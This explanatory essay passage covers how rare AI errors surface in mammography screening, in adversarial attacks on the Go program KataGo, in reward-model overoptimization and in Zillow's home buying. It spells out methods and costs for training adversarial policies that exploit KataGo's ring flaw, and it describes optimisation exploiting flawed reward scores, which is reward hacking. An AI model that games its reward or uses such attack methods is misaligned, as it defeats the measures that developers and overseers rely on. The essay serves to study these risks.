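Breast-cancer screening also benefits from feedback. A biopsy settles whether a suspicious patch is cancer, and later screenings and cancer registries reveal most of the cancers that readers missed within a few years. Vara used later screenings to confirm that the images it had labelled normal were normal. Cruise had no comparable supply of confirmed cases of people under its cars.

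Screening also has a plan for mammograms that the AI cannot read, for instance because of breast implants. Britain's new EDITH trial will send them to two human readers. This works when the software detects that an image is unsuitable. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle differences in how a clinic takes its images can make a model less accurate without setting off the usual detectors of unfamiliar data.

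Even with plenty of data, an AI model can improve mainly on the cases that people already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older version of a screening program, apparently the one used in MASAI, with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

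### Why people miss rare targets

Human readers miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from a safety operator's fading attention because the image stays on the screen until the person decides to move on.

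Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists noticed. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

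Part of this difference is reasonable. Suppose an ambiguous sign is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with the sign has a 91% chance of having it, but if 1% do, her chance is 9%. A reader should therefore be slower to act on the sign in the clinic. But seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were hardly ambiguous. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and that their decisions affected no patient. Evans and colleagues argue, however, that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

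AI triage changes how rare cancer is in the images each radiologist reads. In MASAI, one examination in nine had two readers. If those top-scoring examinations contained 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers, the share that received the top score in the comparison of versions, then roughly one in 20 of them contained a cancer that screening could find, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker among the images that most need attention, which may be part of why the trial went well. It should be stronger among the low-scoring images, where a single radiologist is the only human check on the AI.

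### Following a wrong suggestion

Radiologists may also trust the AI when it is wrong. The tendency to favour a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

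| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no condition without suggestions, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate. In a newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively when using the AI.

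By contrast, when the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, the readers were right more often with the AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, so its percentages don't apply directly to a clinic.

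These results are compatible with MASAI's. Suppose an AI flags 87 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists' detection rate for the other 13 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about four more cancers. The AI makes up for that if it helps them find four more of the 87 it flags. A programme can therefore find many more cancers overall even though its radiologists have become much worse at correcting the AI's misses, so the good overall result is not evidence that people would catch a new kind of AI error. Taib's readers caught about four in ten of the cancers that the AI missed, far short of the 99 in 100 in the earlier worked example.

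PRAIM may show some of the same bias. Among examinations the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the gap could also have arisen because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI.

The design of the check can limit the harm from AI errors. Vara's alerts can only add suspicion to an examination that a radiologist has already called clear, so a wrong alert can cause a needless recall but can't lead the radiologist to dismiss a cancer they have found. Having radiologists judge the images before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong in some cases. Radiologists who saw the advice first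 followed it in 36% of those cases, and those who saw it after making their own judgement wrongly changed their minds in 34%. Showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates by about half.

People also overrule the AI when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used records from 50,000 British women. Twenty-two readers settled the cases where a human reader and the AI would have disagreed, or that needed a final decision for another reason. They removed many of the AI's false alarms but also dismissed some women who later turned out to have cancer.

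### Collapsed lungs and hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measures hidden stratification, in which a model scores well overall but poorly on a subgroup. Its most striking example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on the X-ray. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had one.

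The researchers scored the model by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall score was 0.87. For collapsed lungs with a drain it was 0.94, and for those without one it was 0.77. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. But a patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually in little danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did worse on the rarer cases, where its help would matter most.

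This is one of the clearest examples of errors and stakes rising together. They share a cause, since treatment makes patients safer and also makes their X-rays easier to classify. The same paper also has counterexamples. In a set of limb X-rays, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, yet the model detected them better than anything else. It did worst on worn joints, which were common but hard to see and often badly labelled, and where a miss rarely matters. The model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 95.7% of a type that was even rarer than the subtle ones. How visible a condition is and how well it is labelled can affect detection more than how rare it is.

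Such subgroups are hard to find because nobody has labelled them. A radiologist found the problem with drains by looking through the model's mistakes. The researchers then tried a simple program that groups images by how the model represents them. It produced one group with many errors, where 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. The same method revealed little on the limb X-rays. The problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter in the clinic often don't match the patient information that developers have.

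### Patients and cancers that the trials cannot speak for

MASAI tested one AI system in one country, which invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening. The gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and levels of breast density, but it did not extend to cancers that were not yet invasive. The trial is much less informative about rare types of cancer. A type that makes up 1% of all breast cancers would have occurred about four times in the AI-supported group. If the AI had led radiologists to miss all four, when two radiologists working without it would have found three, interval cancers would have risen by three, for example from 79 to 82, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

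Researchers would need about 250 cases to measure sensitivity for such a type to within five percentage points. At MASAI's rates, they would have to screen about three million women with AI support to get that many.

The EDITH trial is much larger than MASAI but still well short of that. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on it in November. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a clinical trials registry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. A third will have standard screening. For another third, AI will replace the second reader, and for the rest it will decide whether one or two people read the images. At MASAI's rates, each third would include about 17 cases of a cancer type that makes up 1% of cancers.

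EDITH will compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status, and will test several companies' software. That should show whether the Swedish results hold for a more varied population. The trial leaves out women at high risk of breast cancer, who have a separate screening programme. Comparing results by recorded characteristics can also miss a weakness that is unrelated to any of them, such as the one involving chest drains. The trial will enrol women until late 2028 and then follow them for more than three years, so its final figures on interval cancers are unlikely before 2032. By then, clinics will probably be using newer versions of the software than the trial tested.

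## KataGo: a superhuman Go program and opponents who seek out its mistakes

Some AI systems face opponents who look for their mistakes, and the frequency of a rare situation then depends on how easily an opponent can bring it about. A rare type of breast cancer, by contrast, doesn't become more common because screening software handles it badly. The best-documented case of a system with such opponents is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a weak Go program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into a situation that hardly ever arises in normal play.

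### How KataGo learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and capturing a large group usually decides the game.

The programmer David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo plays against itself to train the network, which is adjusted so that its move probabilities get closer to the moves the search preferred and its win estimates get closer to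 the actual results. KataGo's training site had recorded more than 95 million of these games by mid-2026.

Self-play is good at removing common weaknesses, because a flaw that comes up often loses games and training corrects it. But the same network plays both sides. If it rates a strategy as bad, the search rarely explores that strategy, so it rarely appears in the games. To discover a trap that takes dozens of weak-looking moves to set, one copy of KataGo would have to keep making moves it rates as poor until the other copy blundered. Positions that good players avoid therefore stay rare in the training data, even after tens of millions of games.

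### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to find such positions automatically. They kept KataGo fixed and had a new program play against it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. When this attacker searched ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could make unlimited queries but had no access to the network's weights. It started from random play and moved on to stronger versions of KataGo as its win rate rose.

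The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under a strict scoring rule for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

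The second attacker exploited a flaw in KataGo's play itself. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the pattern. The attacker builds a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

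| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Extra search helps defend KataGo, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't protect it completely.

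The attacker loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. It must therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not through greater skill.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

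Wu suggested an explanation in an online discussion, *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one step at a time. It could count a group's liberties by adding them up along the connected stones, which works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can travel round and include the same liberties again, so the ring looks safer than it is. The misjudgement disappears when someone edits such a position to break the ring, even if the inner group is still surrounded, which is good evidence that the ring matters. The counting mechanism is more speculative, and Wu was just over 70% confident in the general explanation.

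### Natural and adversarial frequency

Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A simpler way of counting liberties would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so training put little pressure on the program to learn a better one.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to detect the flaw either. Suppose it comes up in one game in 1,000 and always turns an even game into a loss. Against an equally strong opponent without the flaw, KataGo's win rate would fall from 50% to 49.95%. Detecting a difference that small with 95% confidence would take about 3.8 million games, and the project has played only about two million rating games across all its networks. A flaw that occurs in one game in a million would have come up about 95 times in KataGo's training games and would cause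 one extra loss in every two million games.

These calculations use the flaw's natural frequency, which is how often the situation arises when nobody is looking for it. Its adversarial frequency is how often it arises when an opponent tries to bring it about. The attacker wins almost entirely by capturing rings, so rings must have appeared in at least roughly 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. That is at least about a thousand times the natural frequency. If an opponent could steer every game to the one-in-a-million flaw, its frequency would rise a millionfold.

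How often a flaw shows up in ordinary play is almost no guide to how often it will show up against an opponent who seeks it out, because the latter depends on whether the opponent can steer an ordinary position into one that exposes the flaw. In Go this is possible partly because KataGo's own moves build most of the ring of stones. Common flaws also tend to get fixed, so the ones left for an attacker to find are mostly those that look negligible in ordinary tests.

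This matters even if an opponent controls few of the decisions. In the worked example of routine and rare decisions, the system caused about 101,000 units of harm per million decisions. If an opponent controls 1% of the decisions and makes each one a random rare situation, the harm rises about 11-fold, to 1.1 million. A capable opponent would instead look for rare situations in which the system errs. If it picks only those, the harm rises about 100-fold, to 10.1 million, even though the system still gets 98.9% of its decisions right. An opponent can therefore make rare situations more frequent and also raise the system's error rate in them.

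### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

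Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, with newly trained attackers each time:

- **Ring positions:** KataGo's official training continued to include games that started from ring positions, with the share growing to a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds:** The researchers alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker.
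- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information from point to point.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
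| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Repeated rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated rounds | Ring, the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. The vision transformer is weaker and needs 32,768 visits to match top human players, so its result applies to a program that was only somewhat stronger than those players.

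In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from capturing one stone in return, which brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computing as training the KataGo network it beat.

Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the original ring, with a different size or shape or a different group inside. A human who has learned to handle one version can easily handle the rest, but the defended networks didn't learn the general rule. Training on rings, in some cases many kinds, helped them only with the versions it covered. The vision transformer also lost, which weakens the idea that the main cause was passing information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause,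 since a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore strange strategies.

The defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and after nine rounds the separately trained attacker almost never won once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little computing. During the repeated rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The researchers therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. This is difficult because an attacker needs to find only one workable attack that the defender hasn't covered. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle elsewhere, with each new defence prompting an attack that gets around it.

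### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Newer network designs look promising against old attacks. Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the kind of layers KataGo uses. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, this cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But a test on recorded games can't show how the design would do against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's official networks had also stopped losing to the original attacker, and new attackers then defeated them.

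The KataGo project released its own transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers, so it is unknown whether such attackers could still beat today's KataGo. Researchers found an exploitable weakness in every defended version they attacked up to 2024, and greater playing strength alone is little reason to expect a different result.

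Wang and colleagues had suggested training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. These methods generally made the trained players harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained against each player still learned to win more than half of its games. The results may not carry over to Go, and larger populations might do better.

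A match in July 2026 shows how much harder KataGo is to beat with normal strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin chose a long standard opening in the second game to fill space on the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. That is a mild form of steering, and neither report mentions a ring attack. Shin lost a game even with his two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine gave an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and won.

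### What an attacker needs

The KataGo result may not generalise to other systems, partly because the attacker needed an enormous number of practice games against a copy that never changed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Most systems may be reasonably safe from opponents who encounter them only through ordinary use.

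But an attacker has to pay for the search only once. If the search costs C, and each attempt succeeds with probability s and brings in a gain g, the attack pays for itself after N attempts when

N × s × g > C

Training the ring attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which would cost roughly $53,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. If an attack on a payment system cost the same to develop, worked half the time and brought in $1,000 per success, it would recover that cost after about 107 attempts. Later attacks were cheaper to find. After about 500 processor-days, or $12,000 at the same rate, the separately trained attacker was winning more than 60% of its games against the nine-round defender at 256 visits.

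An operator can make a system's mistakes harder to find by limiting each user's queries and watching for patterns that look like probing. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defended system while the attacker is still learning. A bank that freezes an account after a few odd transactions gives a fraudster very little to learn from. These measures work less well if the attacker can practise on a similar system. The ring attacker trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. A 6.1% success rate is poor in a Go match, but an attacker who can retry freely would succeed about once in every 16 attempts.

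A single mistake is also unusually damaging in Go, because one captured ring loses the game and the player can't take the move back. Many real systems can limit the harm from each error. For example, a bank can cap or delay payments so that an attacker who reliably deceives its software still gains little each time. Such limits reduce h even when they can't reduce p or e. They are much harder to apply when a single error releases secret data or fires a weapon.

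Human oversight might have prevented these losses, since even a novice can learn to recognise the threat to a ring. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until the move before the capture, so a supervisor who stepped in only when that estimate fell would have been too late. The supervisor would have needed to know about the threat in advance and to trust that knowledge over the judgement of a much stronger player.

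### Which decisions have an opponent

Fraud detection, computer security and war all involve opponents who gain from a system's mistakes. A fraudster learns whether each payment went through and can adjust the next one. A malware author can often buy the security product they want to defeat and test their software against it in private, much as the Go attacker practised on a copy of KataGo. A military opponent usually gets fewer trials but may have far more money and a stronger motive. For such systems, the error rate on past cases poorly predicts the error rate under attack. Developers learn more by paying skilled attackers to break the system and recording how much time, access and computing they needed.

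No opponent steers the weather towards conditions that a forecasting model predicts badly, although storms may become more common as the climate changes. Nor does an opponent choose which tumours appear on mammograms. In such cases, how often a situation occurs naturally is a reasonable guide to how often the model will face it, unless an optimiser selects for the model's errors, which can happen without any hostile intent.

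Most driving, like the weather, involves no opponent, because other road users generally want to avoid a crash too. The floods and closed lanes that Waymo's cars mishandled weren't meant to trick them, but someone could choose to attack a driverless car. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI coding agents develop attacks and defences for a simulated car on a clear 60-metre route. In 40 runs with an attacker present, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed six times. The experiment was small, and a simulated attacker may have options that a person at the roadside doesn't. Still, Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on thousands. Waymo's crash record is good evidence of how its cars cope with ordinary traffic, but not of how they would cope with sabotage.

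## Choosing the highest score: how optimisation finds a measure's rare errors

KataGo's attackers had to search for its weakness, but optimisation can make a system's rare errors common even when nobody wants it to fail. Generating many options and keeping the one with the highest score is enough, because an overrated option is more likely to be chosen than an equally good one that is scored correctly.

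### How one flawed answer in a thousand comes to win

Suppose that a language model writes several answers to a question and a learned score picks the best. One answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the score overrates so badly that a flawed answer beats every sound one. If someone picks an answer at random, the chance of a flawed one is 0.1%. If the score picks from n answers, a flawed one wins whenever at least one is present, which has a probability of

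1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose also that sound answers have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that the score ranks them perfectly, and that a flawed answer has a quality of −10.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 |

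More answers help at first, because the best of 30 sound answers is much better than a typical one. Quality peaks at about 35 answers, after which the growing risk of a flawed winner outweighs the gain. With 1,000 answers, the winner is usually flawed. Selection has made the flaw more than 600 times as frequent among winners as among random answers, without any change to the score or the model that writes the answers. A tester who checked the score on random answers would still find it right 99.9% of the time.

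### Where true quality peaks and falls

Developers use learned scores like this to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer optimises the chatbot for the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation goes further. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" stand-in for true preference. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

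They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example above. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, the researchers tracked how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using a measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

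best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they erode, and both depend on the method and the reward model. The gold score starts at zero, rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at the best of 32 answers, for example, the best of 60,000 would be no better than a random answer. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

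Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data slowed the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect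 stand-in for human preference.

Rare errors only partly explain these curves. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, some of the apparent gain is noise, but true quality still rises with the score. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the gain is real. A fall in true quality therefore needs another cause, which Gao and colleagues expect is mainly answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. That would make the fall a problem of novel situations, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

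Later work has found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a new law that includes the amount of preference data and explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

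### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The worked example makes the strong assumption that a flawed answer outscores every sound one. Suppose instead that the score gives each flawed answer exactly 3, about as much as the best of several hundred sound answers. The top-scoring answer is then flawed 8% of the time among 100 answers and 16% among 1,000, but almost never among 10,000, because with that many, some sound answer almost always scores above 3. So whether more optimisation selects flawed answers or good ones depends on how large the score's errors can get.

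*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes this precise by writing the score U as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme errors are not vanishingly rare. Financial returns are an example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a very high average score while barely changing its behaviour. If the model raises the total probability of answers whose error exceeds some large t to c/t, its average score rises by roughly c or more, because each of those errors is more than t. The KL divergence from the original model is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those answers grew, and this shrinks to zero as t increases.

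For example, suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Producing answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution of answers. Producing answers with errors above a million in one case in 100,000 raises the score by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

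If true value is light-tailed, a model that stays so close to the original must also have almost the same average true value. The score can therefore rise without limit while true value barely improves. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that the model fails to improve, not that it does harm. The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, and Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely produce a different one. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, optimisation can raise true value indefinitely.

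The researchers then tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed, which counts against the strong form of the claim. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

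These tests cannot exclude very rare errors. An answer that occurs once in 100,000 would appear in only about 15% of samples of 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. But on this evidence, runaway scores from heavy-tailed errors are not typical of reward models.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either, since Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors and true value were not independent. In their example, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for mediocre answers, those with a value between −1 and 1, whose scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Both distributions are light-tailed and the errors average zero, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because large errors are more common than equally large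 true values. However hard someone optimises, the average true value ends up no higher than 1.

### Zillow: owners choose which errors to accept

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Zillow Offers, a service that used automated valuations to make quick cash offers for homes, which it then resold. Homeowners did the selecting, since they could refuse an offer that was too low and sell elsewhere, but had good reason to accept one that was too high. The homes Zillow bought therefore included a disproportionate share of those it had overvalued, even if its valuations were right on average.

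*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that companies of this kind, known as iBuyers, paid about 3.6% less than others did for similar homes and resold them for about 5% more than they had paid. A simple model shows how easily selection can cancel out such a discount. Suppose that the company's valuation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, and that it offers 3.6% below its valuation. Suppose also that owners know what their homes are worth and accept any offer no more than 3.6% below that.

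| Error across the whole market | Offers accepted | Average overvaluation of the homes bought |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 16% | 2.6% |
| None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 6.4% |

Even with no market-wide error, the company overvalues the homes it buys by 4.0%, more than its discount. If it misjudges the whole market, it buys about five times as many homes when its valuations are too high as when they are too low. The effect is weaker in practice because real owners know less than assumed here, and some will accept a low price for a quick sale. One of Buchak's co-authors gives a similar threshold in a Columbia Business School article. In the researchers' fuller model, a valuation error just above 5% can attract enough of the wrong sellers to make the business collapse.

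Zillow (2021) announced the closure on 2 November 2021, along with a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. The division that included the service lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. That quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

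The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the loss was roughly 8% of a home's price. In the simple model, the company overpays by only 2.8% after its discount, even when valuations across the market are 5% too high. Misjudging the market was probably the larger cause of the loss, and selection made the loss worse by increasing purchases when the valuations were too high.

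Zillow said home prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. According to the Inquirer, it had first blamed a labour shortage, and its results also mention limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. A backlog can explain slow sales, and holding homes for longer exposes a buyer to more changes in price, but it doesn't explain why Zillow paid too much. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a further reason, that the business needed too much capital to reach a profitable size, which helps explain why Zillow closed the service instead of improving its valuations.

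Buchak and colleagues' evidence on adverse selection shows that iBuyers earned their lowest returns on homes that were hard to value. The iBuyers bought none in the hardest-to-value quarter of the market, where prices depend on things like the view or a neighbour's neglected house. The data come from the industry's earlier years, 2013 to 2018 according to Stanford GSB, so they don't measure what went wrong at Zillow in 2021. In the researchers' model, a buyer who valued homes perfectly but slowly would get almost no business, because sellers come to iBuyers for speed. A careful human appraisal of each home would therefore have removed much of the reason to use the service.

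The Zillow case supports the premise that selection changes which errors occur when a system is used. Errors that would have cancelled out over all the homes Zillow valued added up over the homes it bought. But the case is not an example of a rare decision with very high stakes, because no single purchase mattered much to Zillow and errors of a few per cent are not rare.

### AI agents that game their grading

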